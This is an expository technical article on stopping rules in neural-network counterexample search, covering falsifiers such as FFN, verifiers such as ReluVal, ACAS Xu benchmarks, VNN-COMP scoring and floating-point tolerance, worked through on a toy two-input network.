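# Stopping rules in the search for neural-network counterexamples, and what each one proves

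## The search for a violating input and the ways it can end

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as it should on every input in some range. Falsification tries to find one input on which the network misbehaves. Researchers pursue both with safety-critical uses in mind, such as aircraft collision avoidance, where one bad output on an untested input could cost lives. Both rely on a program that searches for a bad input. If the program finds one, or proves that there is none, the question is settled. Very often, though, it stops because its search intervals have become very small or its time has run out, and then it is much less clear what the search has shown.

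Here, a neural network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. The input passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once training has fixed the weights, anyone who has the network can compute its output for any input.

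The other definitions come from Das and Mohalik (2021), *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*. A property consists of an input domain D and a condition on the network's outputs. D sets a lower and an upper bound for each input, so it is a rectangle if the network has two inputs and a higher-dimensional box if it has more. The condition may compare an output with a constant or with another output, and may join several such comparisons with "and" and "or". The network is safe with respect to the property if the condition holds for every input in D. A counterexample is an input in D for which the condition fails.

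### A network small enough to solve by hand

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, explain their verifier, ReluVal, on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. In the example, the network steers an unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance x to an intruder and the intruder's angle of approach y, and outputs a steering angle. The first hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the second computes x + y, and the output neuron subtracts the second value from the first. The input x ranges over [4, 6] and y over [1, 5].

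On this domain the two hidden sums never fall below 11 and 5, so the ReLUs have nothing to cut off and the network reduces to

f(x, y) = (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y.

This grows with x and with y, so its smallest value is 6, at the corner (4, 1), and its largest is 16, at (6, 5). Since f is continuous, it also takes every value in between, so the exact output range is [6, 16].

Wang and colleagues ask whether f is at most 20. It is, with a margin of 4, which is the distance between the network's worst output on the domain and the property's limit. Das and Mohalik use the same network and domain but ask whether f is less than 15, which is false. The counterexamples are the inputs with x + 2y ≥ 15, which fill a triangle with corners at (6, 5), (5, 5) and (6, 4.5). The triangle has area 1/4 and the domain has area 8, so the property fails on 1/32 of the domain, or about 3 per cent. In Das and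 Mohalik's illustrative run, the first three samples are (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4), with outputs 8, 14 and 13, which all satisfy the property. The program later draws (6, 5), which gives 16 and violates it.

The toy example is easier to solve than a realistic network because no ReLU switches between its two regimes anywhere in the domain, so the function is linear and checking the corners is enough. In a network of realistic size, many neurons are active on one part of the domain and zero on another, so the function consists of many linear pieces and the worst output can lie anywhere in the box. Three hundred ReLUs allow up to 2^300 on-off patterns, though most never occur.

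### One input against all the others

"Violated" means that the output for at least one x in D breaks the condition, and "safe" means that the output meets the condition for every x in D. Exactly one of these is true, but proving them requires quite different kinds of evidence.

The evidence for "violated" is a single input, given as a list of n numbers. Anyone can check it by running the network on those numbers and looking at the output, so a counterexample that passes this check is valid even if the program that found it has bugs. No practical list of test inputs can prove "safe", because there are too many possible inputs. An interval of real numbers contains infinitely many points, and even counting only the values a computer can store, five 32-bit inputs have up to 2^160 combinations, roughly 10^48. A proof of safety therefore has to deal with whole regions at a time, typically by computing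 output bounds that hold for every input in a box and finding enough such boxes to cover the domain.

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, has written this asymmetry into its rules. Nobody knows the right answer to most of its problems in advance, so the organisers need a way to settle disagreements between programs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers put the burden of proof on the program that claims a violation, and accept the claim if and only if that program produces a valid counterexample. Only a program that claims a violation can be expected to show evidence. Programs that answer "safe" do not have to provide a proof that others can check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still list such proofs as a longer-term goal in *The 7th International Verification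 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, so for now accepting a "safe" verdict partly means trusting the program that issued it.

Although a counterexample is easy to check, finding one can be very hard. Verification is NP-complete even for simple properties, which means, roughly, that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. SAT ReLU, one of the competition's benchmarks, encodes random logical formulas as small networks with one input per variable. Each network has a counterexample if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula. Anyone who could always find counterexamples quickly could therefore also quickly solve these satisfiability problems, which are notoriously hard.

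### Falsifiers, verifiers and the word "sound"

A falsifier is a program that searches for a counterexample and cannot prove that none exists. The falsifier FFN, by Das and Mohalik, draws random samples and shrinks its search box towards those that come closest to breaking the property. A verifier can also prove that the domain contains no counterexample. The verifier ReluVal computes interval bounds on the output and splits a box in two when the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. In practice, verifiers also do a good deal of falsification. ReluVal tests sample points in the boxes it cannot yet prove safe, and NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first runs a fixed number of simulations and attempts a proof only if they find no counterexample.

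Researchers in falsification and verification use the word "sound" in different senses. Das and Mohalik call FFN "sound but not complete", meaning that any counterexample it reports really does violate the property. They add that if it ends without finding one, nothing follows about the network's safety. Wang and colleagues call an estimate sound when the computed output range always contains the true one, so if the computed range respects the limit, the network is proved to respect it too. A reader who knows the word from verification could easily assume that a sound falsifier also proves safety, which it does not attempt to do.

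It is clearer to define "sound" separately for each verdict. "Violated" is sound if every counterexample the program reports is real. "Safe" is sound if the program never reports it when a counterexample exists. By these definitions, FFN is sound for "violated" but cannot prove "safe". A program is complete if, given enough time, it is certain to reach a correct verdict of "safe" or "violated". FFN is incomplete because it can shrink its box around a region with no counterexamples and leave the violating corner outside.

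### ACAS Xu and the scale of the problem

Much of the literature uses the ACAS Xu benchmark, which consists of 45 networks and 10 properties. ACAS Xu is the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs: the distance between the aircraft and an intruder, two angles that describe their relative position and heading, and their two speeds. The six hidden layers have 50 ReLUs each, 300 in all. The five outputs are scores for the possible advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the advice with the lowest score. Ladner and colleagues count 186 problems, since the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

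Properties 1 and 2 have the same input domain because both concern an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500, and property 2 requires that it not be the highest of the five scores. Das and Mohalik report that nnenum, a complete verifier, declared property 1 safe on all 45 networks and property 2 violated on 43 of them. As with the limits of 20 and 15 in the toy network, the verdict depends on both the network and the property, so a network can only be called safe with respect to a particular property. A domain can also consist of more than one box. Property 6, for example, leaves out a band of angles around zero, so its domain is a pair of boxes, which a program can search one after the other.

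ACAS Xu networks are small by the competition's standards, with about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases) each. Kaulen and colleagues list networks ranging from 100 parameters, for the smallest SAT ReLU instances, to 138 million, for an image classifier called VGGNet16, and the 2026 edition covers the same range. The number of inputs also affects the difficulty, and it matters greatly for a search that divides up the input domain. One family of networks in the competition has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, whereas VGGNet16 has about 150,000 inputs. Halving every side of a box once produces 4 pieces with two inputs and 32 with five, but with 150,000 inputs the number of pieces has some 45,000 digits.

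### Four endings and three answers

A search of the kinds described here can end in four ways:

1. The program finds a counterexample.
2. The program proves safe a set of boxes that together cover the input domain.
3. The box or boxes still in play become narrower than a preset width threshold, written θ, and the program stops narrowing or splitting them.
4. The time budget runs out, which is a timeout.

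FFN can stop when it finds a counterexample, reaches the width threshold or times out. Only verifiers can end with a proof that covers the domain. A counterexample or a covering proof settles the question. If the search stops at the width threshold or a timeout, part of the domain remains undecided, but the program still has to report something.

The program usually reports "sat", "unsat" or "unknown", terms that come from the older field of logical satisfiability. They tend to confuse newcomers because the query describes a counterexample rather than the property, so "sat" means that the property fails. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal meaning of queries in the language that the competition uses. A query is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the inputs makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For the toy network and the limit of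 15, the assertions are 4 ≤ x ≤ 6, 1 ≤ y ≤ 5 and f ≥ 15. The point (6, 5) satisfies them all, so the answer is "sat" and the point is a counterexample. If the last assertion is changed to f > 20, no point satisfies all three, so the answer is "unsat" and the network's output never exceeds 20 on these inputs.

Even a correct "unsat" may apply to a slightly idealised version of the network. Roy and colleagues point out that many programs treat the network as a function on the real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step.

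In this formal account, a query has only two truth values, so "unknown" describes the run rather than the network. The competition accordingly gives 0 points for an "unknown", as it does for a crash or a timeout, while a correct "sat" or "unsat" earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

A program's answer does not always show why its search stopped, and "unsat" does not always mean that it found a covering proof. ReluVal answers "timeout" when its rounds of splitting reach a preset number, regardless of how much time has passed. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program in the 2026 competition, tries a quick attack and then two methods of bounding the output, and answers "unknown" if these fail, even with time to spare. SobolBox is more troublesome because it is a falsifier that returns "unsat". It samples the domain, uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and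 answers "unsat" if the range it has found excludes a violation. Its entry in the report by Ladner and colleagues calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because a range that comes from samples lies inside the true range instead of enclosing it. The three harmless samples from the toy network show how this can go wrong. Their outputs span [8, 14], which is below 15, so a program that took this for the full range would answer "unsat" despite the counterexample at (6, 5). SobolBox's optimiser would be unlikely to miss that corner, but SobolBox relies on the same inference.

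## Stopping because a violating input was found

A search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, because one violating input disproves the property. In each round, FFN draws a fixed number of samples from its current box and runs the network on them one by one. In the algorithm that Das and Mohalik give, FFN stops at the first sample that violates the property, without drawing the rest of the round. It checks whether the box has become too narrow only after a full round without a violation. ReluVal tests only a few points in each box that it cannot yet prove safe, by default just the midpoint.

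Of all the results that can end a search, a violating input takes the least computation to confirm. Running an ACAS Xu network once on that input takes roughly 13,000 multiplications and a tiny fraction of a second. By comparison, ReluVal took about four hours in 2018 to check property 1 on the 45 networks, and anyone who doubted the result would have had to run a verifier again.

### Replaying the input

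Anyone who wants to rely on a reported counterexample should first check three things:

1. The input lies in the domain.
2. The network that will actually be used, run again on this input, gives an output that can be compared with the property.
3. That recomputed output breaks the property.

The domain check has to enforce every bound. For example, property 6 of ACAS Xu leaves out a band of angles, and an input inside that band is not a counterexample, however bad the network's advice is there. Rounding can also push an input outside the domain. The 32-bit number format cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the nearest value is about 0.1000000015, so an input placed on an upper bound of 0.1 ends up slightly above it.

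The second check matters because some programs never run the network in the ordinary way. Reluplex, a verifier older than ReluVal, treats the network as a system of constraints and solves for the input and the neurons' values together. Its counterexample is a solution in the solver's own arithmetic, and rounding errors can make that solution differ from what the network does. Wang and colleagues found that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were false for this reason, and they left two ACAS Xu networks, 4_2 and 5_3, out of a comparison because of them. By their account, neither network has a real counterexample, so replaying one reported counterexample on each network would have exposed the error.

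A program can also find a valid counterexample but write it out incorrectly. Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, had a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output, so the inputs it submitted were invalid. Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, and credit it with 254 "unsat" answers and no "sat" answers. Its search may well have found genuine violations, but nobody could confirm them from the files it produced.

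In the 2025 competition, each program was supposed to submit both the violating input and the network's output for it. Some left out the output, and others gave one that differed from the organisers' result. The rules were ambiguous about such cases. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs with ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks in the standard ONNX file format.

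Such a replay confirms the violation only for the network as ONNX Runtime executes it on the organisers' machine. Someone who runs the network on different hardware, or with lower numerical precision, should repeat the replay in that setup. The result is the same for most counterexamples, but it can change for those that barely violate the property.

### An output of exactly 15

At the point (5, 5), the toy network's hidden neurons compute 25 and 10, and the output is 15. The property requires an output less than 15, so the point is a counterexample even though its output only equals the limit. If the property required an output of at most 15, the same point would satisfy it. A program therefore has to distinguish "less than" from "at most", but Agate's code for reading properties did not support strict inequalities when its author submitted it.

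The computer makes no rounding error at (5, 5) because it can represent all the numbers involved exactly. It may make one elsewhere on the line x + 2y = 15. At (5.16, 4.92), for example, a computer using the usual 64-bit arithmetic stores both coordinates with tiny errors. These errors cancel, so the exact output for the stored input is still 15. But the first hidden sum needs one more binary digit than the format has. After rounding, the network returns 14.999999999999998, and the replay rejects a genuine counterexample.

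At (5.8, 4.6), the error has the opposite effect. The exact output for the stored input is about 10^-15 below 15, so the property holds, but the computed output is exactly 15 and the replay therefore accepts a violation. This is a false alarm if the property is about the ideal function on the real numbers, but not if it is about the output of a computer that steers an aircraft.

A search can easily run into a borderline hit. Suppose a program tests the midpoint of every undecided box and, if the midpoint is not a hit, halves the side with the greatest influence on the output. This is ReluVal's scheme without its further optimisations. On the toy network, the program cuts y at 3 and then at 4, x at 5, and y at 4.5. If it works through the boxes level by level, its first hit is (5.5, 4.75), the midpoint of the box with x in [5, 6] and y in [4.5, 5]. The output there is 5.5 + 9.5 = 15.

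The corner (6, 5) is much better evidence. Its output of 16 exceeds the limit by 1, which is hundreds of trillions of times the rounding error in these examples. It is therefore worth running a few more evaluations after finding a violation, to push the output further past the limit. Raising both inputs from (5.5, 4.75) to their upper bounds is enough. Neither FFN nor ReluVal does this by default, since both accept any violation, however slight. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into finding counterexamples that hold on different hardware.

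### How much tolerance to allow

Their suggestion came from a problem in the 2025 competition, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier years. Some inputs broke a property on the machine where the search ran but not in the replay, because different hardware had rounded differently. The organisers published two sets of results. The official placings required the recomputed output to break the property with no tolerance, while the alternative also accepted outputs that missed a violation by up to 10^-6.

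In the competition's regular track, that small allowance raised the total number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. SobolBox, the falsifier that also answers "unsat", accounted for 382 of the additional ones. Each program kept the same number of credited "sat" answers, while its number of credited "unsat" answers fell by exactly as much as its errors rose. Presumably some near misses now counted as valid counterexamples, which made any "unsat" answer for the same problem wrong.

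Ladner and colleagues explain why allowing a tolerance is unsatisfactory. It changes the question, so a problem with no counterexample may acquire one. Suppose we want to show that the toy network's output is at most 16. This property holds with a margin of zero, and a verifier can prove it. With an output tolerance of 10^-6, the point (6, 5) counts as a violation because its output is 16, which is within the tolerance of being above 16. The proof and the counterexample would then both count as correct. A tolerance on the inputs causes the same problem. The output is above 16 at (6.000001, 5), so this point would count as a counterexample even though it lies outside the domain.

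For 2026, the organisers therefore separated exact violations from near misses. The input must satisfy the original bounds exactly, and the organisers then run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and proves every "unsat" answer for the same problem wrong. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10^-4, the program still gets full credit, but its counterexample does not count against programs that answered "unsat". The point (5.16, 4.92) would be a near miss in 64-bit arithmetic, although it is a counterexample in exact arithmetic.

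This seems a sensible compromise, since programs aren't penalized for rounding differences and a near miss can't overturn a proof. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its results, so fixing the software and hardware makes the judgement reproducible, though it still depends on that setup. Outside a competition, a near miss is useful to an engineer because an output within 10^-4 of the limit means that the margin is practically zero, even if the property holds.

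### What one counterexample leaves open

A confirmed counterexample shows that the property fails, but it shows little about the size of the violating region. A minimum size can be estimated from how far the output exceeds the limit and how fast the output can change. Suppose that changing each input coordinate by at most δ changes the output by at most Lδ, for some known positive number L. If the output at a counterexample exceeds the limit by d, then every input in the domain whose coordinates all differ from the counterexample's by less than d/L is also a counterexample.

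For the toy network L is 3, because the output is x + 2y. At (6, 5) the excess is 1, so every point with x ≥ 5⅔ and y ≥ 4⅔ must violate the property. This square has an area of 1/9, a little under half of the true violating region's 1/4. At (5, 5) the excess is zero, so the guarantee covers only the point itself. In large networks, the values of L that are easy to prove are usually far too high, so the guaranteed region tends to be tiny. Some verifiers can instead compute the full violating region. NNV, for example, has an exact mode that does this for networks that allow it.

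Finding one violating input does not show whether there are violations elsewhere. In one of their tests on ACAS Xu, Wang and colleagues found counterexamples in two separate ranges of an input, from −0.2 to −0.186 and from −0.103 to 0, and report none in between. A search that stopped at its first counterexample in one range would not have found the other range.

The rest of the domain may also contain large safe regions, and stopping at the first hit misses much of what further search could show about them. When the midpoint search on the toy network reaches (5.5, 4.75), it has already proved that every input with y ≤ 4 is safe, because the output there is at most 14, but the overall answer is still "violated". By default, ReluVal looks for that single answer for the whole domain, but users can set it to continue splitting after a hit. The box that contains the hit is worth splitting too,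 because part of it may be safe. In ReluVal's terminology, a box is insecure if it contains at least one counterexample, and in the toy example exactly half of the box with the first hit satisfies the property.

Wang and colleagues used this option on an ACAS Xu network that should have advised a strong right turn. They fixed the two angles and both speeds and let the distance to the intruder range from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal found counterexamples only at distances above 6402.36. Knowing this range is much more useful to a designer than knowing a single bad distance, because the system could avoid relying on the network within it. Measuring how much of a domain such a search has proved safe is a separate step, which also has to account for undecided boxes.

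A counterexample refutes only the property as written, which may be stricter than necessary. Verifiers often check robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that a domain expert may not regard every such counterexample as a real violation. Replaying the input only confirms that the network behaves as the program reported, so someone has to look at the input and judge whether the change in the answer matters.

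If the counterexample does matter, the designer may want to repair the network. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the counterexamples to the training data and retraining the network. But this changes the weights, so the retrained network may handle the old counterexample correctly and fail on a new one, possibly in a box that the verifier had proved safe for the old network. The search therefore has to start again on the whole domain.

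## Stopping when a sampling search has shrunk its box

A random search that finds no violating input could go on forever, so it needs another stopping rule. Das and Mohalik make FFN sample from a smaller and smaller box and stop once the box has shrunk almost to a point. By then all the samples give practically the same output. That output is sometimes the network's worst, but FFN may instead have cut the counterexamples out of the box many rounds earlier.

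### How FFN narrows its box

FFN first turns the property into an optimisation problem. If an output must stay below a limit, FFN searches for the output's maximum, and if it must stay above one, FFN searches for its minimum. It therefore maximises f for the toy property "f is less than 15" and the "clear of conflict" score for property 1 of ACAS Xu.

This method works less well for properties that compare several outputs. Property 2 fails when the "clear of conflict" score is higher than the other four, and FFN again maximises that one score. Suppose that score is 900 at one input, where another score is 950. At a second input it is 600, and all the others are below 550. Only the second is a counterexample, but the search ranks the first higher. Maximising the gap between the "clear of conflict" score and the highest of the others would avoid this problem, but Das and Mohalik's rules always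 pick a single output. For property 7, under which neither strong turn may have the lowest score, FFN follows only the score for "strong right".

Once it has a target, FFN repeats the following steps, starting with the whole input domain as its box:

1. Draw samples uniformly at random from the box and run the network on each. If one violates the property, report it and stop.
2. If every side of the box is at most θ wide, stop.
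3. Add the best sample from earlier rounds, then divide the samples into the k best and the rest.
4. Pick one of the k best samples and one of the network's inputs, both at random.
5. For each rejected sample, move a bound of the chosen input to a random point between the rejected sample's value and the good sample's value. This puts the rejected sample outside the box. The other inputs keep their bounds.

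The loop also ends if time runs out. For ACAS Xu, Das and Mohalik set θ to 10^-6 and the timeout to 60 seconds, and drew 30 samples per network input, or 150 per round. For the toy network, they drew three samples per round and set k to 1 and θ to 0.01.

With 150 samples, each cut removes most of an input's range. If the 149 rejected samples are spread evenly over the range, the nearest ones on either side of the best sample are on average about 1/75 of the range apart, so a cut that excludes every rejected sample leaves less than that. About four such cuts would shrink a range of length 1 to below 10^-6.

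Narrowing the box can make a counterexample much easier to find. In Das and Mohalik's illustrative run on the toy network, the best of the first three samples is (6, 4). FFN picks the input x and raises its lower bound to 5 and then to 6, which leaves only the line x = 6 with y between 1 and 5. Every point on that line with y ≥ 4.5 is a counterexample, so each new sample has a 1 in 8 chance of violating the property, up from 1 in 32. The program then draws (6, 5), which is a counterexample.

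### A run that cuts the counterexamples away

The same steps can fail with other samples. Suppose the first round draws (4, 5), (6, 1) and (5, 2), with outputs 14, 8 and 9. None violates the property, and (4, 5) is the best. If FFN again picks x, it uses the rejected sample (6, 1) to move the upper bound on x to a random point between 4 and 6, say 4.7, and then uses (5, 2) to move it to a random point between 4 and 5, say 4.2.

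The new box has x in [4, 4.2] and y in [1, 5]. The largest output there is 4.2 + 2 × 5 = 14.2. All later boxes lie inside this one, so no later sample can reach 15, no matter how many samples FFN draws. Counterexamples still fill 1/32 of the domain, but they all lie outside the box. The search can therefore end only when both sides have shrunk to θ or the time has run out.

Every counterexample has x ≥ 5, and the sample (5, 2) always pushes the upper bound on x below 5, though not always to 4.2. Any cut of x after these three samples therefore removes every counterexample. If FFN had picked y instead, it would have raised the lower bound on y and kept the counterexamples near the corner (6, 5). It picks either input with equal probability, so half of all runs that start with these samples lose every counterexample after one round. The point (4, 5) has a high output because of its y value,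 but a cut of x still keeps the search near x = 4.

That first cut removes 90 per cent of the domain based on two outputs, 8 and 9. Nobody has computed a bound on the output in the discarded part. A verifier such as ReluVal drops a box only after proving it safe, and if it stops splitting at a width threshold, we still know which boxes are undecided. FFN keeps no record of the parts it discards. When both sides of its box have shrunk to 0.01, the box covers at most 1/80,000 of the domain.

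So θ measures how far the search has converged, not how much of the domain it has covered. The final box can still be proved safe. The toy network's output changes by at most three times as much as its inputs, so once both sides of the box are no longer than 0.2, no output in it can exceed an output sampled there by more than 0.6. In the failing run no sample exceeds 14.2, so no point in such a box can reach 15. Narrowing the box further to 0.01 is therefore unnecessary.

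A few extra samples just outside the final box would expose this failure. At (4.3, 5) the output is 14.3, higher than anywhere in the box, which shows that the search has stopped at a boundary created by its own shrinking. FFN does not include this check. In a network with several separate peaks, the check would also miss a box that had shrunk around a peak other than the highest.

The run failed largely because the sample was so small. With 150 samples in the first round, FFN would have more than a 99% chance of hitting the violating triangle before making any cut. But a realistic network may have counterexamples in only a millionth of its domain, and then 150 samples are as likely to mislead the search as three are here.

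### What the underlying optimiser guarantees

FFN takes its method of narrowing the box from RACOS ("randomized coordinate shrinking"). *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification* (Yu, Qian and Hu, 2016) introduced RACOS to optimise functions that a program can evaluate but not differentiate. RACOS sorts its samples into good and bad, and learns a box that contains a good sample and no bad ones. It has a mathematical guarantee, which might also apply to FFN.

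The guarantee concerns the number of evaluations that RACOS needs to come within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. Call the inputs that achieve this the target set. Let v be the fraction of the domain that the target set fills, and p the average probability that a sample from the learned box lands in it. RACOS draws a share λ of its samples from the box and the rest from the whole domain. A sample then hits the target set with average probability (1 − λ)v + λp, and apart from a term for the samples that learning requires, the bound is

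ln(1/δ) / ((1 − λ)v + λp).

On the toy network the highest output is 16, so with ε = 1 the target set is exactly the set of counterexamples, and v = 1/32. With δ = 0.01, plain random sampling (λ = 0) needs about 150 evaluations. Yu and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in their experiments. At that value, if every learned box misses the target set, as in the failing run, p is 0 and the bound rises to about 2,950 evaluations, which is 20 times the number for random sampling but still finite. FFN's published algorithm draws every sample from its box, so λ is 1. With p = 0 the denominator is zero, so there is no bound.

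FFN also cannot recover from a bad cut, because each box lies inside the previous one. RACOS has this second safeguard because it starts every round's cuts from the whole domain.

Yu and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that the number of evaluations grows only polynomially with 1/ε and the number of inputs. This needs assumptions about the function and about the boxes:

- The function has to get worse at a controlled rate away from its best input. The loss in value must lie between two fixed multiples of powers of the distance.
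- The mistakes that RACOS makes in separating good inputs from bad must be largely independent of where the target set lies. Yu and colleagues call the departure from independence the error-target dependence.
- The learned box must be small compared with the set of good inputs that it approximates. The ratio of the two is the shrinking rate.
- The error in separating good from bad must fall fast enough as the number of samples grows.

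The toy network meets the condition on the function, because its output falls short of 16 by (6 − x) + 2(5 − y), which is always between 1 and √5 times the distance from (6, 5). The run therefore fails because of the boxes, and the conditions on them are much harder to check in advance.

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, dispute the second assumption for a later version of RACOS that draws one sample per round. They point out that the error-target dependence can be small even when the learned region is completely wrong. In that case a divisor in the proof of the bound can become zero or negative, which invalidates the proof. They replace the assumption with a more direct one, that every learned region contains at least some fixed fraction η of the target set, but the region left after the fatal cut on the toy network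 contains none of it.

This seems the right condition for falsification too, since a search can only find counterexamples that are still in its box. But nobody can check it without knowing where the counterexamples are. Even if it held, the result would be a probability of finding a near-worst output within some number of evaluations, and the constants that determine this number are usually unknown for a trained network.

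### Restarting with a new seed

In the published pseudo-code, FFN terminates when its box reaches θ. But in Das and Mohalik's experiments, if an attempt found no counterexample, FFN changed the seed, the number that initialises its random generator, and tried again until it found one or the 60 seconds were up. Keeping the old seed would have reproduced the same samples and cuts.

This makes θ a restart rule that determines when FFN abandons a box. The run ends only when FFN finds a counterexample or times out. Restarting also makes up for much of what FFN lacks compared with RACOS, because every attempt begins by sampling the whole domain. On the toy network, with three samples per round, the first round of each attempt has a 9 per cent chance of hitting a counterexample. Even if every cut removed all counterexamples from the box, the probability of fifty attempts all missing would be below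 1 per cent.

If the counterexamples fill any positive fraction of the domain, the chance of missing them all goes to zero as the number of restarts grows. The rate depends on that fraction, which is unknown before the search, so no finite number of restarts can prove the network safe.

As a restart rule, θ mainly affects speed. If it is very small, FFN spends many rounds refining a box that contains no counterexample, but if it is large, FFN may abandon a box just before finding one. I roughly estimate that a θ of 10^-6 would still allow dozens of attempts in a full minute. With five inputs scaled to ranges of about 1, and about four severe cuts needed for each, an attempt should take some 30 rounds, or 4,500 samples. FFN processed about 3,700 samples per second on the slowest network in Das and Mohalik's tables.

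### How often FFN misses

We can judge a falsifier's misses only if we know which networks are unsafe. For ACAS Xu, that information came from nnenum, the verifier that Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*. It passes whole sets of inputs through the network, one neuron at a time, and splits a set in two whenever a ReLU would be active on one part and zero on the other. Bak and colleagues report that nnenum decided properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks (180 instances), taking under ten minutes per instance on a laptop.

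Das and Mohalik report that FFN found a counterexample for all 51 instances that nnenum classified as unsafe. These were 43 networks for property 2, three each for properties 3 and 4, and one each for properties 7 and 8. FFN found no counterexample for property 1, which nnenum proved on all 45 networks.

This means only that FFN succeeded at least once on each unsafe instance. Das and Mohalik ran FFN 100 times per instance, and their tables list only the instances on which it found a counterexample in more than 90 runs. Eight of the 51 unsafe instances are missing. Seven are among the 43 unsafe networks for property 2, and the eighth is property 7 on network 1_9, where FFN follows only one of the two scores that matter. Das and Mohalik do not give the hit rates for these eight, which could be anywhere up to 90 per cent.

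FFN's success rate matters a lot to anyone who runs it twice and finds nothing. Two runs will both miss about one time in a hundred if FFN finds a counterexample in 90 per cent of runs, but about four times in five if it does so in only 10 per cent.

FFN succeeded in all 100 runs on every listed instance except property 2 on network 1_6, where it succeeded in 96. But many of these instances were easy. On the three networks that violate properties 3 and 4, FFN needed one sample on average, so most of the domain must violate the property. On 19 of the 36 networks listed for property 2, it needed fewer than 150 samples on average, so it usually finished by plain random sampling, before making a single cut.

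| Property and network | Average samples to a hit | Hits in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Property 3, network 1_7 | 1 | 100 |
| Property 2, network 3_9 | 35 | 100 |
| Property 2, network 2_9 | 2,012 | 100 |
| Property 2, network 3_2 | 18,921 | 100 |
| Property 8, network 2_9 | 22,643 | 100 |
| Property 2, network 1_2 | 35,872 | 100 |
| Property 2, network 1_6 | 69,740 | 96 |

The harder instances are a better test of the narrowing, but Das and Mohalik compare FFN only with two verifiers, nnenum and Neurify, and not with random sampling on the same number of evaluations, so it is unclear how much the shrinking box contributes. The difficult networks are also unevenly distributed. At least four of the seven that FFN often missed have numbers beginning with 1, and the three listed networks in that group, 1_2, 1_4 and 1_6, needed between about 11,000 and 70,000 samples each.

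FFN's advantage was speed. On a laptop processor in 2021, it found most of the listed counterexamples in a few hundredths of a second, while nnenum typically took between one and several seconds. Those times are now only of historical interest, but it still makes sense to run a falsifier first, as Das and Mohalik propose, and leave the instances on which it finds nothing to a complete verifier.

The verifier is necessary because an unsuccessful run looks the same whether or not the network is safe. FFN fails on property 1 because no counterexample exists, but when it fails on property 2 for one of the seven difficult networks, it has missed a real one. Both runs restart until the minute is up and end without a result, which Das and Mohalik identify as FFN's limitation. The correct answer in both cases is "unknown".

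### The units of θ

A width threshold of 10^-6 means little without a unit. Das and Mohalik apply the same θ to all five ACAS Xu inputs, which include a distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. They list the bounds of each domain in these units but do not state whether FFN rescales the inputs before searching.

Whether the inputs are in physical or scaled units changes the distance that θ represents by a factor of about 60,000. If distance is in feet, a width of 10^-6 is about a third of a micrometre. The benchmark's network files use scaled inputs, in which one unit of distance is about 60,000 feet, so the same width is about 2 centimetres. Both widths are too small to matter to an aircraft, but FFN's stopping rule requires every input's range to be this narrow. With physical units, the program would therefore keep cutting the distance range long after the other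 inputs had met the threshold.

The search might also reach the limits of the computer's number format. Between 32,768 and 65,536, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004. Near a distance of 60,000 feet, an interval is therefore either at least that wide or has no width. A threshold of 10^-6 would have the same effect as a threshold of zero, so FFN could stop only once the distance interval had shrunk to a single value.

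Storing the bounds as 64-bit numbers avoids this, because their spacing near 60,000 is less than 10^-11. But if the network takes 32-bit inputs, the computer rounds all the distances in a very narrow interval to the same one or two values. FFN's new samples would then differ only in digits the network never receives. The problem hardly arises with scaled inputs, because an interval of width 10^-6 near 0.6 still contains about 17 different 32-bit numbers.

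A simple remedy is to define θ as a fraction of each input's original range. For property 2, the distance runs from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet, a range of about 4,800 feet. A relative threshold of 10^-6 would stop the narrowing at about 0.005 feet, just above the spacing of 32-bit numbers. It would correspond to the same physical distance if the inputs were scaled.

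## Stopping when exhaustive splitting reaches a minimum width

A verifier that splits the input domain exhaustively can run forever, as FFN can, so it may also need a width threshold. With exhaustive splitting, though, a counterexample can exist only in the narrow boxes left at the end.

### Bounding a box and halving it

ReluVal starts with a single box that covers the whole input domain. It bounds the network's output over the box, and if the bounds satisfy the property, it needs no further work on that box. Otherwise it tests the box's midpoint. If the midpoint satisfies the property, ReluVal splits the box in half along one input dimension and checks each half the same way.

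The two halves of a split box together make up the whole box, so once no open box is left, the closed boxes cover the domain and the property holds. This proof is valid only if the bounds enclose every output, which is why ReluVal rounds them outward.

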